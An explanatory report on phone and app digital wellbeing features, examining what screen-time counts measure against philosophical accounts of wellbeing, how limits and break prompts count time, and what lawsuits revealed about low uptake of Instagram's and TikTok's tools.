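# Screen-time limits, break prompts and usage dashboards: what they show about measuring user wellbeing, and what follows for AI assistants

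## What are digital wellbeing features, and what idea of wellbeing do they rest on?

Digital wellbeing features are tools that phone and app makers offer as protection against harmful or unwanted use. The common ones are a dashboard showing time spent in each app, a daily time limit, a prompt to take a break, and quiet hours when the phone holds back notifications. Google, Apple, Facebook and Instagram announced versions between May and August 2018, and makers of AI assistants (general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT) adopted the same tools in 2025 and 2026.

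Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a person's life is going for that person. Digital wellbeing features count minutes of use, unlocks and notifications, because a phone can record these but can't observe wellbeing itself.

### Where the tools came from

The criticism behind these features began inside Google, where in 2013 the designer Tristan Harris circulated a slide deck urging colleagues to minimize distraction. Marsden's *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)* reproduces the text. Harris argued that successful products exploit weaknesses that people share. People are bad at predicting where a choice will lead, so someone who taps on a related video does not expect to be awake at 2 a.m. regretting it. Unpredictable rewards keep people refreshing an inbox, much as they keep a gambler playing a slot machine. Fear of missing one urgent message makes people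 check all the trivial ones. When the next item takes no effort to reach, people don't stop to ask whether they want it. Harris thought a company that gave up these tricks would lose ground to its rivals, so change had to come from a firm large enough to set the standard.

The deck spread and launched a movement called Time Well Spent, according to Center for Humane Technology's *About us*, a history by Harris's own nonprofit. A speaker biography, RadicalxChange's *Joe Edelman*, credits Edelman with originally coining the phrase as the name for a family of metrics, after he worked on metrics for Couchsurfing, a site that matches travelers with hosts. In a talk transcribed as Amara's *What does it mean to spend our time well?*, Harris held up Couchsurfing as a model because it counted the good hours that guests and hosts spent together. He said every design goal needs a matching measurement.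 The critics therefore accepted measurement but objected to what companies measured.

By January 2018, investors were applying pressure too. The activist fund JANA Partners and the California teachers' pension fund CalSTRS (2018) together held about $2 billion of Apple shares. They asked Apple to let parents enter a child's age when setting up a phone and then choose limits suited to that age. The existing controls mostly offered full access or none. They added that Apple could afford this because its business did not depend on excessive use. At Facebook, whose business did depend on attention, Mark Zuckerberg announced that product teams would now aim at "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He wrote that connecting people mattered more than maximizing their time on the site. He also noted that time spent interacting was more profitable than time spent passively watching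 (WGBH, 2018).

Google moved first, in May 2018. Its launch text, *Android P*, states that "technology should help you with your life, not distract you from it." The new dashboard showed time in each app, unlocks and notifications; a timer nudged users as they neared the limit they had chosen for an app, then turned the app's icon gray; and a bedtime mode faded the screen to grayscale. The stated purpose was to help users understand and control their use and find the balance they wanted. Apple followed on June 4 with Screen Time. Apple's *iOS 12 introduces new features to reduce interruptions and manage Screen Time* (2018) gives a nearly identical purpose, to help customers "understand and take control of the time they spend" on their devices. Screen Time also counted how often people picked up their devices. Facebook and Instagram followed on August 1 with a dashboard, a daily reminder and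 a way to mute notifications. In *New Tools to Manage Your Time on Facebook and Instagram*, Ranadive and Ginsberg (2018) hoped that people's time on the apps would be "intentional, positive and inspiring". They conceded that how people spend their time matters as well as how much they spend, but the dashboard showed only the amount.

Harris was unimpressed, arguing that as long as advertising pays for a service, the company will want more of its users' time, whatever settings it offers. Quartz's *Technology's “Time Well Spent” movement has lost its meaning* (2018) concluded that a social movement had become a marketing strategy. But the companies did not get the idea only from Harris. Google's researchers had noticed complaints about notifications as early as 2015. For the study behind Google's *The search for JOMO* ("joy of missing out"), they interviewed and shadowed 19 people in the United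 States and Switzerland, and reviewed existing data from 112 others. People described habit and, above all, an obligation to answer messages at once. Screen time is a poor measure of that obligation, since forty ten-second replies a day add up to less than seven minutes.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

None of the launch texts explains what wellbeing is. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three groups, a scheme that goes back to Derek Parfit's work in 1984.

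Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain, with both words taken broadly. Jeremy Bentham thought the value of an experience depended on its duration and intensity. A screen-time total measures only duration. To measure intensity, a phone would have to ask people at scattered moments how they feel, and *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2020) pairs hedonism with measures of momentary mood. The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, without their being able to tell that the experiences were fake. Most people recoil from plugging in. If they are right to, a feed that kept its users perfectly content all day could still be bad for them.

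Desire theorists hold that wellbeing consists in actually getting what one wants. On this view, someone who wants to write a novel gains nothing from hallucinating that they wrote one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* attributes the theory's popularity to economics. Economists could not measure pleasure directly, but they could infer preferences from people's choices. If choices reveal preferences, an hour of scrolling is evidence that somebody wanted to scroll, and engagement (how often and how long people use a product, and how much they click, post or reply) can look like a measure of wellbeing.

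Parfit objected to the simple version of desire theory with the example of a free, plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a fierce desire for itself every morning. An addict satisfies a great many desires and is no better off. So desire theorists restrict which desires count. Some give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as not wanting to be an addict, while others count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. A phone built on a restricted theory would ask people what they meant to do and whether they did it, or how satisfied they are with their lives overall.

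On the third view, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Philosophers call these things an objective list, which usually includes friendship, knowledge, achievement and health. People who talk about "flourishing" generally have such a list in mind. To measure wellbeing this way, a phone would have to record whether its owner saw friends, slept and learned anything. Someone would also have to choose what goes on the list, which leads critics to call the view elitist. One reply is a hybrid view, on which the listed goods count only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

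The features of 2018 fit the second family best. Google's later statement of purpose, *Great technology should improve life, not distract from it*, describes a balance that "feels right" to each person, and Facebook's reminder goes off when users reach the amount of time they want to spend. No company recommended an amount of its own. The dashboard informs users, and the limit lets a considered choice, made in the settings menu, override a passing wish. *Digital Wellbeing Redefined* (Zhao, Li and Sobolev, 2024) later defined digital wellbeing in similar terms, as a match between people's intentions and their behavior, for the sake of their long-term wellbeing. Features for children are the exception and work more like a short objective list. The parent decides, the investors wrote of a "developmentally optimal" amount and type of access, and Apple let parents keep chosen apps, such as Phone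 or Books, open after the limit.

Letting adult users judge what is good for them is defensible, since otherwise a technology company would decide for a billion people. But time limits only let users express what they want, on reflection, as a number of minutes.

### From an aim to a number

Social scientists call this step operationalizing a construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses "construct" for something that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Operationalizing a construct means replacing it with something observable. The simplest way is to pick one quantity, such as income, as a proxy that stands in for the whole construct.

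The proxy may be a poor stand-in for what it is meant to measure, or the counting may be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the second problem with a British benefits system that totaled wages over a rolling month. It could count paychecks of £1,000 on March 30 and April 29 in the same period and calculate that the claimant earned £2,000 a month. Facebook's dashboard had a milder fault of this kind. It covered one app on one device, so a user who switched to a laptop appeared to have cut down.

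Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) breaks it into components, several of which can be used to assess a count of screen-time minutes. One is whether the measure covers everything relevant about the concept. A minute count doesn't, because it omits what the person was doing. Three others are whether the count agrees with other measures of the same thing, such as reported mood; whether it picks up something else instead, such as having a job that involves a lot of messaging; and whether it predicts what wellbeing ought to predict. Checking those three requires data, but no amount of data will settle whether to count happy moments or friendships in the first place. Jacobs and Wallach call such disputes debates about values and want people to conduct them openly as such.

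A proxy can also work well until someone uses it as a target. In the early 1970s, central banks set targets for monetary quantities that had moved in step with inflation, and the relationship broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in 1975, writing about statistical regularities that governments use for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes that the familiar general version of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is Marilyn Strathern's.

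*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) quotes Google's 2012 statement that if people were watching more YouTube, "it signals to us that they're happier" with what they had found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, later said that the target of more viewing had favored conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe the rest of the media is lying stay and watch more. By 2018 Google was still treating time spent as a measure of wellbeing, but it now offered timers on the premise that less might be better.

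How bad this gets depends on the measure's errors. A measure can be treated as the true goal plus an error, so pushing the measure up raises some mixture of the two. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proved that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. When they are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from error, and pushing further is either useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) dropped the assumption that goal and error vary independently, and found that the nature of the effect stays the same when extreme values of both are rare. Very large errors are plausibly common in watch time, because the longest hours come from people who cannot stop watching or from televisions left on in empty rooms.

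Less screen time does not always go with greater wellbeing. The investors who wrote to Apple cited survey research by the psychologist Jean Twenge in which teenagers who used devices for an hour or less a day were happier than those who used none. This is only a correlation, but anyone who uses the research to justify limits has reason not to aim for zero.

### Sixty minutes, twice

Suppose Ana spends an hour on a video call with her father, while Ben, who meant to be asleep by eleven, scrolls through a video feed until midnight. A count of minutes records 60 for both. A fuller dashboard does somewhat better. Apple's sorted use into categories and showed use after bedtime, so Ben's hour might stand out. But Ana's might too, if she calls at midnight because her father lives eight time zones away and is free then.

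A hedonist would judge each hour by how it felt and what came after it. Ben may have laughed a lot, but the hedonist would weigh that against his groggy morning. Ana's hour was good if she enjoyed it. If her father is ill and the call upset her, the hedonist has to rate the hour lower unless it brought her enough comfort later to make up for it.

Desire theorists would disagree about Ben. Judging by his choices, he got exactly what he wanted for an hour, but he didn't get what he had intended at ten o'clock. The revisions to desire theory that followed Parfit's addiction case favor that intention. Ana's case is easier because she wanted to talk to her father and did, whether or not she was upset.

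Someone who holds an objective list theory would count Ana's call as part of a close relationship, even if she made it out of duty. They would count Ben's lost sleep as a small loss of health. If he had spent the hour watching astronomy lectures, they would also count the knowledge he gained in his favor.

In the ordinary version of the story, all three theories rank Ana's hour above Ben's. Happier Lives Institute observes that the theories often agree on what makes a life go well, even when they disagree about why. The count of minutes doesn't rank one hour above the other, so a 45-minute limit on both apps would interrupt the call and the feed at the same point.

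Minutes could still be a good enough measure. If most of Ben's phone time is like that hour, a lower weekly total will mean more sleep, which he cares about. People use income as a stand-in for socioeconomic status, though it also leaves much out. The usefulness of minutes depends on how much they leave out and whether that matters in practice. It matters little if people limit only the apps they regret using, because their choice of apps supplies the missing information. It matters much more if users, companies or courts start to treat a lower total as the goal.

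## How do time limits, break prompts and dashboards work?

Nearly all of these features follow the same basic steps. The software detects that someone is using an app, adds the time to a total and compares the total with a threshold. When the total reaches the threshold, the software interrupts the user, usually with an option to continue. A dashboard only shows the total and leaves users to decide whether it is too high.

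The app timer on Android phones is one example of a time limit. Suppose Ben gives his video app 30 minutes a day. Google's *Manage how you spend time on your Android phone with Digital Wellbeing* describes screen time as which apps a user has had on screen and for how long. So the phone adds up the time Ben's app has been on screen since midnight, and at 30 minutes it closes the app and dims its icon. To use the app again before the total resets at midnight, Ben has to delete the timer in the settings.

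Break prompts and daily limits count time differently. Instagram explains on a 2024 help page that its break reminder counts only uninterrupted time in one session, whereas its daily limit adds up time over the whole day. Bedtime modes and quiet hours start at a set hour, however long the user has spent on the phone that day.

### Limits set on the phone

Apple and Google make the operating systems that phones run on, so their limits can cover every app on a phone. For years Apple let users set App Limits for single apps or categories such as games. Apple's *Use Screen Time on your iPhone or iPad* explains that these limits reset at midnight and that users could delete them at any time.

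iOS 27, the iPhone software from fall 2026, has Time Allowances instead. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, an allowance is a daily cap on a category, such as Entertainment or Social Media, and a daily total also applies to everything together. An app stays available until either runs out. A separate schedule sets which categories are available at which hours. If an app's developer has declared a matching website, time on the site counts too, so users can't avoid the limit by switching to it. Users can exempt particular apps and people so that a limit doesn't cut them off from their family.

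Apple's restrictions are easier to get past for a user who knows the passcode. In the older version, a user who locked the phone for scheduled hours could type the passcode and open an app for 15 minutes, an hour or the whole day. A child without the passcode could take one extra minute, once, and then had to ask a parent. Parents can still grant extra time in iOS 27, and Apple (2026) now shows them guidance suited to the child's age when they choose an allowance. In 2018 the companies had left the amount entirely to users and parents.

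Android users can protect their timers with a separate four-digit PIN. This works well against a child or roommate who borrows the phone, but less well as a commitment device, meaning a restriction that people place on their own later choices, because the person who chose the PIN knows it. Android also has a Focus mode, which pauses chosen apps and silences their notifications. Users can temporarily lift this restriction with a button labeled "Take a break".

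Google's *Reclaim your time with Pause Point* concedes that timers "can be easy to snooze" and that total lockouts aren't always practical. Pause Point, which Google announced in May 2026, instead delays an app for ten seconds when the user opens it and displays the question "Why am I here?" During the wait, the user can do a breathing exercise, set a timer, look at favorite photos or go to another app, such as an audiobook. The user has to restart the phone to turn Pause Point off. Designers call small obstacles of this kind friction.

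Pause Point stays off until the user turns it on, and users choose which apps count as distracting. In August it worked only on Google's newest phone, according to Android Authority's *Android 17's new distraction-killer is a Pixel 11 exclusive, Google confirms* (2026). By October it was reaching older Pixel phones and some OnePlus phones, according to Schenck's *Google's latest anti-doomscrolling tool is shedding its Pixel exclusivity* (2026).

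### Limits inside the apps

Social media companies also offer their own features, each covering a single app. Instagram has two for adults, a daily limit and Take a Break. A spokesperson told Fortune (2022) that the daily limit only sends a notification, while Take a Break fills the screen. Users can ask for a break reminder after 10, 20 or 30 minutes and dismiss it by tapping "Done", according to TechRadar's *How to limit your Instagram usage on iOS and Android*.

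The spokesperson was responding to criticism of Instagram, which had just removed daily limits shorter than 30 minutes, so users could no longer set a limit of 10 or 15 minutes. Instagram may have since restored the 15-minute option, because an undated iDownloadBlog guide, *How to receive a daily reminder to limit your time on Instagram*, lists it.

Teenagers on Instagram start with a one-hour limit. A parent who supervises the account can choose whether the app reminds the teenager to leave or blocks access, according to *How to Set an Instagram Time Limit for Your Child*, a guide from AirDroid, which sells parental-control software. In August 2026, Instagram's owner, Meta, agreed to introduce stricter rules for under-18s in the United States, with a hard two-hour limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*).

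TikTok's best-known screen-time feature is a 60-minute daily limit for users aged 13 to 17, which is on by default. When the hour is up, teenagers can close the app or enter a preset passcode to continue, according to TikTok's help page *Screen time* (July 2023). TikTok (2023) presented the passcode as a way to make teenagers take "an active decision" to continue. They can also turn the limit off, but if they then spend more than 100 minutes on the app in a day, TikTok prompts them to set a limit again.

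North Carolina's attorney general sued TikTok in October 2024, partly over a screen-time limit that teenagers can bypass with a passcode. The State of North Carolina's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* alleges that TikTok tells teenagers the passcode, 1234, and that advertising the feature as a limit deceives parents because it doesn't cap teenagers' time. TikTok's help page confirms that the passcode is preset and that entering it lets the user continue. The state also alleges that Douyin, the Chinese version of the app, limits some minors to 40 minutes a day and may make heavy users wait five seconds between videos, which would mean that TikTok's parent company already knows how to build a firm limit.

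Parents can also set a firmer time limit on TikTok. Once a teenager reaches it, they need a passcode from their parent to reopen the app, according to Presser, TikTok's head of operations and of trust and safety. Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, describes this as a one-time code for that day. Presser gives the example of a parent who allows 30 minutes on weekdays, but Internet Matters, which advises parents on online safety, says the shortest limit is 40 minutes and directs parents who want a shorter one to other software.

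TikTok interrupts teenagers' feeds at 10 p.m. with a guided meditation, according to its 2025 guide for parents. It stops push notifications at 9 p.m. for users aged 13 to 15 and at 10 p.m. for those aged 16 and 17. Users of any age can also schedule break prompts based on time spent "in a single sitting", a feature TikTok (2022) introduced.

YouTube's break reminder pauses the video until the viewer dismisses the message or presses play. It is on by default for users aged 13 to 17 and off for adults, according to Google's *Take a break reminder*. Users can also set a daily limit, as low as zero, for Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief videos. Google's *Set a Shorts feed limit* says they can dismiss the message that appears when they reach it. Parents can set the Shorts limit for their teenagers, and Chrome Unboxed, a technology site, reported a plan to make the parents' version impossible to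 dismiss. YouTube may add a limit that covers all videos. *Watch too much YouTube?* (Schenck, 2026) reported signs of one in November, but Google had not launched it.

### What counts as a minute

Two features can show different totals for the same evening because they count different things. Android counts an app while it is on screen, so a recipe left open on the kitchen counter adds to the total, but a podcast playing with the screen off does not. YouTube's break timer doesn't run while someone watches downloaded videos or casts to another screen, so a family could cast YouTube to the television all evening without getting a reminder.

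YouTube's dashboard uses the viewer's watch history. Google's *Time watched profile* explains that the dashboard leaves out anything watched in a private window and any video the viewer has removed from the history. A viewer can therefore lower last week's total by deleting videos. If the viewer pauses the history, the statistics disappear.

Some displayed times are wrong. On one version of the same help page, Google acknowledges that "time watched on computers is reported incorrectly" because of a known issue. The notice doesn't give the size or direction of the error, so users can't correct for it. North Carolina's accusation against TikTok concerns whether the 60-minute limit really limits anything, since a teenager can type 1234 and keep watching even if the app counts the 60 minutes exactly. The state also criticizes TikTok's other time tools, including its dashboard, but much of that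 passage is blacked out in the public copy of the complaint.

Totals also depend on which devices and accounts the software counts. Apple can combine the time from all devices signed in to the same account if the user turns on sharing between them. Limits inside an app usually apply to an account, which gives teenagers another way to avoid them. North Carolina alleges that teenagers can get around TikTok's parental controls by using a web browser or signing in to a different account.

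Adults mostly choose their own threshold from a list the company offers. For teenagers, the company sets the initial threshold. When TikTok announced its 60-minute default for teenagers, it acknowledged that there is "no collectively-endorsed position" on how much screen time is too much. Without one, a default of 45 or 90 minutes would have been about as easy to defend.

### Ninety minutes in one sitting, or in thirty visits

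The definition of a session can matter more than the threshold. Suppose Carla and Dev each spend 90 minutes a day on the same app, where closing the app ends a session. Carla uses it in one sitting, and Dev opens it thirty times for three minutes each. Both have a break prompt set to 20 minutes and a daily limit of 60 minutes, and both dismiss every interruption and carry on. The last row of the table adds a ten-second pause at every opening, like Pause Point's.

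| Feature | Carla: one sitting of 90 minutes | Dev: thirty visits of 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20-minute break prompt | Four prompts, at 20, 40, 60 and 80 minutes | None |
| 60-minute daily limit | Once, with 30 minutes still to come | Once, at the end of the 20th visit |
| 10-second pause on opening | One pause | Thirty pauses, 5 minutes in all |

Dev never gets a break prompt because his count resets every three minutes. Even a five-minute setting would never trigger one. Yet his day may be the more disrupted of the two. The people Google's researchers interviewed before 2018 complained of habit and of having to answer messages at once, which sounds more like thirty short visits than one long one. Android's dashboard would show the difference because, unlike a break timer, it also counts how often the user opens each app.

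YouTube resets the break timer when a user closes the app or pauses a video for more than 30 minutes. If Dev leaves the app open with a video paused and comes back every 15 minutes, his visits count as one session. Assuming that the timer keeps its count during a pause, he gets his first prompt two minutes into the seventh visit and has had four by the end of the day, the same as Carla. If he waits 31 minutes between visits, he gets no prompts because the timer resets each time.

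Carla can get past the daily limit just as easily without meaning to. Apple's App Limits and Android's timers both reset at midnight. If she watches from 11:15 p.m. on Monday to 12:45 a.m., she uses 45 minutes of Monday's hour and 45 of Tuesday's. The limit doesn't interrupt her that night, though late-night scrolling is one of the things people most want such limits to stop. It interrupts her on Tuesday evening instead, after 15 more minutes. A break prompt would have interrupted her at 11:35 p.m. on Monday.

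Dividing the time between apps has a similar effect. If Carla spends 45 minutes on each of two social apps, and each has its own one-hour timer, neither timer goes off. An Apple allowance of one hour for the whole category would run out two-thirds of the way through her 90 minutes.

None of these counts depends on why Carla or Dev opened the app. Apple's categories indicate purpose only roughly and can be wrong. A baker who takes orders through Instagram uses up her social media allowance by working. If she exempts the app, her evening scrolling is exempt too. Pause Point includes a question about purpose, but the user judges the answer. YouTube suggests that parents adjust the Shorts limit themselves, for example to zero when a teenager needs YouTube for homework or to 60 minutes for a long car trip, but the software receives only the new limit and not the reason for it.

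## How many people use the features, and what did companies count as success?

Companies seldom publish how many people use their digital wellbeing features, so most known figures come from lawsuits. The most detailed are about Take a Break, Instagram's prompt to stop scrolling after a set time. In August 2026, four US states took Instagram's owner, Meta, to trial in Oakland, California, accusing it of misleading the public about the risks its apps posed to teenagers. Current and former employees testified about how few teenagers had used the prompt and why Instagram had left it off by default for nearly three years. A settlement ended the trial before a verdict, so no court has ruled on their testimony.

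### The figures for Take a Break

Instagram launched Take a Break in December 2021 as an opt-in feature. In *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online*, Adam Mosseri (2021), the head of Instagram, wrote that the company was encouraged to see teenagers using it and that early tests showed that "once teens set the reminders, more than 90% of them keep them on." The day after the post, he testified before Congress about social media's effects on young people, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*.

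The post did not include the share of teenagers who had set a reminder. At the trial, the states produced an internal document showing that the share using the feature was 1.8% at one point, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Mosseri confirmed that Meta had never disclosed the figure. He said the prompts had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped."

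George Volichenko, a data scientist who joined Instagram's mental wellbeing team in April 2022, gave much lower figures. He testified that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up Instagram's features meant to curb excessive use, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. His team also found that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users turned on Take a Break and then took the break.

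Other accounts define these numbers differently. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* gives 0.165% as the share who enabled the prompt. *Apps may keep giving us tools to break our addiction to them* (Schenck, 2026) gives a range of 0.165% to 0.2% for the share of teenagers who used it properly.

Two more figures come from related court documents. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a review of such documents for a research institute at Georgetown University, reports that 0.4% of teenagers activated the feature. Novaknown's *Instagram’s Teen ‘Break’ Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026) puts activation at 0.18% in the first half of 2022, citing *Expert Report of Dimitri A. Christakis, M.D., M.P.H* (Christakis, 2025), which the pediatrician wrote for the plaintiffs.

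Since 1.8% is ten times 0.18%, someone may have misplaced a decimal point, or the two figures may describe different dates. Mosseri accepted a range of 1% to 2% when the states' lawyer suggested it. Either figure means that at least 98% of teenagers were not using the feature.

### Ninety percent of a small number

The published claim and the low uptake are compatible. Suppose 100,000 teenagers use Instagram, and 90% of those who set a reminder keep it.

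| Share who set a reminder | Teenagers who set one | Teenagers who keep it | Teenagers who never set one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 1,800 | 1,620 | 98,200 |
| 0.4% | 400 | 360 | 99,600 |
| 0.18% | 180 | 162 | 99,820 |

Retention is 90% in every row because the calculation includes only teenagers who set a reminder. Mosseri could have made the same claim if only twenty teenagers had set one and nineteen had kept it.

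High retention is also weak evidence that people find a reminder useful. People who look for a setting and turn it on probably want it more than most users do, and after that they count as keeping it unless they turn it off. Mosseri didn't say in his post how long the teenagers in the test had kept their reminders on.

The table also doesn't show how many teenagers stopped scrolling. Only Volichenko's figure, as The Next Web reports it, counts teenagers who took the break, rather than everyone who had the reminder on. That figure is under 0.165%, or fewer than 165 teenagers in 100,000. If 1,800 of those 100,000 had the reminder on at the time, at most one in eleven was acting on it, and the feature would have failed because users ignored it. If only 180 had it on, as many as nine in ten may have been acting on it, and the feature would have failed because hardly anyone turned it on.

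Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, said that two in 1,000 still amounts to hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed. That would require Instagram to have at least 100 million teenage users worldwide, since 0.2% of 100 million is 200,000. A feature that helps 200,000 people may be worth building. But a parent reading Mosseri's 2021 post would have wanted to know how likely their own child was to be using the reminder, and the percentage is more useful for that.

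Stekloff also pointed out that the tool would not suit some teenagers. Someone who makes many short visits, like Dev in the earlier example, may have a problem with the app but never trigger a reminder. Other teenagers have no trouble stopping and don't need one. So the share of all teenagers who used Take a Break understates its reach among those it could have helped.

Still, many more people reported a problem than used the feature. Chapman and Steinberg cite a survey of Instagram users in nine countries, in which 38% felt they had spent more time on the app than they liked and nearly 20% said they had trouble controlling their time. The survey covered Instagram users in general, so the shares for teenagers may differ. But even if only 5% of teenagers had trouble controlling their time, that would be more than twice the 1.8% who used the prompt.

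### Why Instagram left the prompt off

Volichenko's team argued for turning Take a Break on automatically for younger teenagers, who could then opt out, but the team did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he testified. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*, explains that core metrics are Meta's measures of how long and how often people use its products. A break prompt that works ends some sessions early, which lowers those metrics.

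Volichenko said there was a lot of fear inside Instagram that an opt-out safety feature would cause large declines in these metrics, which several levels of leadership would then have had to report upward and explain. On his account, the proposal could fail even if every manager involved cared about teenagers, because each had to answer for engagement.

According to SBS, leaders also declined to turn on Quiet Mode, which silences notifications, by default for younger teenagers. Volichenko said switching the safety features on by default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. Quiet Mode reached 8.7% of teenagers, several times as many as Take a Break, though Volichenko said the setting was hard to find.

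Meta had predicted the low uptake. According to Chapman and Steinberg, it forecast before the launch that 99% of teenagers would not use Take a Break, and it expected the opt-in version to have no effect on time spent or revenue. The forecasts show that Meta chose the opt-in version expecting it to make little difference. They don't prove that Meta wanted the feature to fail, since anyone who builds optional settings learns that few people use them.

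Meta did set a target for uptake, but it was very low. Novaknown, again citing Christakis, reports that the company cut its target for the first half of 2022 from 0.6% of teenagers to 0.25%. Actual uptake was 0.18%, below even the reduced target.

This doesn't fit easily with what Volichenko said under cross-examination. Stekloff asked him whether a communication about the tool had been a sham. "No, it was accurate," he replied, adding that they had reached their goal but that he had wanted a more ambitious one. The Next Web takes this to mean that the states' own witness declined to accuse Meta of lying, which helps the defense. But which communication he meant is unclear. Mosseri's post appeared four months before Volichenko joined the team, and his remark about reaching a goal sounds more like a reference to an internal announcement about uptake. Either way, the states argued that Meta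 misled people by publishing the 90% figure without the other number, which could be true even if the figure was accurate.

Volichenko also testified that when he raised the low figures, his manager told him not to worry. Daily Journal's *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits* (2026) reports that the manager said the team "exists partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits." If that was the aim, the feature succeeded as soon as Meta could point to it, however few people used it. This is one former employee's account of a conversation, although he testified under subpoena and without pay. Mosseri said there were "no silver bullets" and presented Take a Break as one of many safety features that Meta tries to improve.

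### What the 2024 default changed

Witnesses disagreed about why so few teenagers had used the prompt. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), Mosseri said "Most teens didn't want it" and that Instagram went ahead anyway. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, said Take a Break was "designed to fail" because most people never change such a setting and because users could snooze the reminder. He compared it to a car whose driver has to switch on the airbag before every trip.

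In September 2024 Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which give users under 18 stricter default settings. Reports from the trial agree that these accounts turned Take a Break on by default. Mosseri called the earlier low uptake "entirely moot" after that change. A lawyer for Colorado replied that the states had sued Meta in 2023, before the change. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* summarizes the states' theory that Meta found out its features didn't work, kept quiet, and released an effective version only under legal pressure. Mosseri denied stalling. The dates fit the states' theory, but they would be the same if Meta's managers had been persuaded by the argument that Volichenko's team had made.

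In 2025 Meta said that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 keep the default restrictions on. Unlike the 90% in Mosseri's post, this is a share of everyone in the age group, so it measures how many have the restrictions. But it covers privacy and messaging settings as well as break prompts. Users under 16 also need a parent's consent to loosen the settings, and some may put up with a prompt they dislike to avoid asking. The 97% excludes 16- and 17-year-olds, who can change the settings themselves. Their figure would be a better test of Mosseri's claim that teenagers didn't want the feature.

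Even so, the change of default weakens Mosseri's explanation. People mostly leave settings as they find them, and that alone could explain why almost nobody turned the reminder on, why those who did kept it, and why nearly all younger teenagers now keep the defaults. These numbers are therefore weak evidence of what teenagers want.

A setting can also be on without working properly. Outside researchers tested 47 of the safety tools in Teen Accounts and found that 17% worked as described, according to Overturned's *Instagram's Teen Accounts are Sugar Pills for Parents, not Safety for Kids*. Bejar co-wrote the report, so it does not come from a neutral party.

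TikTok's internal data show more clearly how much having a feature on can differ from acting on it. Chapman and Steinberg report that from January 2024 to January 2025, between 77% and 91% of users had the daily limit reminder, which TikTok had made a default in 2023. Only about 1.5% had screen-time breaks switched on, and 0.7% to 1.8% had sleep reminders. One of the plaintiffs' experts counted seven steps to adjust the settings, and TikTok had found that only 37% of users knew it had screen-time tools.

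Defaults clearly determine how many people have a feature on, but people can have a feature on and still ignore it. In an undated internal study, TikTok found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of its videos suggesting a break. Turning those videos on for everyone would have raised uptake to nearly 100%, but most people would still have swiped past them.

### TikTok's test of the one-hour limit

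TikTok also measured whether its 60-minute limit for teenagers changed how long they spent on the app. The result became public by accident after Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024. The state had blacked out the confidential parts of its complaint, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could still read them by copying and pasting the text. A judge then sealed the document, but other news organizations had already seen it.

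According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, Kentucky describes an experiment in which teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107 with the time-limit prompts, a reduction of about 1.4%. If every teenager had stopped at the limit, the average would have been 60 minutes or less, so many of them must have entered the passcode or turned the limit off. The average can hide larger individual changes, since it would also fall by 1.5 minutes if one teenager in forty cut an hour a day and the rest changed nothing. Independent experiments on time limits, discussed later, can better show who changes and by how much.

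Kentucky also says that TikTok chose three metrics for judging the limit's success. The first was "improving public trust" in TikTok through media coverage, and none was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the limit cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day from the average in the experiment. It would therefore have reconsidered a limit that brought average use down to 95 minutes a day, even though the advertised limit was 60 minutes.

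Chapman and Steinberg found a stricter limit in other documents. TikTok's research and development chief wrote that the company could accept a 5% drop in time spent by groups such as minors and excessive users. Product teams treated this as a guardrail metric, a number that a new feature must not worsen by more than a set amount. The heaviest-using tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app. A 5% drop from 242 minutes would be 12 minutes, leaving nearly four hours a day. An employee noted that these users also saw ads, so the tools could reduce revenue.

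The documents give different figures for how much the tools reduced use. Chapman and Steinberg also cite Christakis's account of tests in which minors' use fell by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 on weekends. Those drops are roughly seven to ten times the one Kentucky reports. The tests may have covered different tools or heavier users. A cut of 10 minutes is 9% for a teenager who spends 108.5 minutes a day on the app but 4% for one who spends 242.

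Software companies routinely use guardrails to check that a new feature has not reduced use, because a sudden drop can mean that something is broken. But a time limit is supposed to reduce use, at least for people who want to use the app less. By capping the reduction, TikTok limited how effective it would allow the feature to be.

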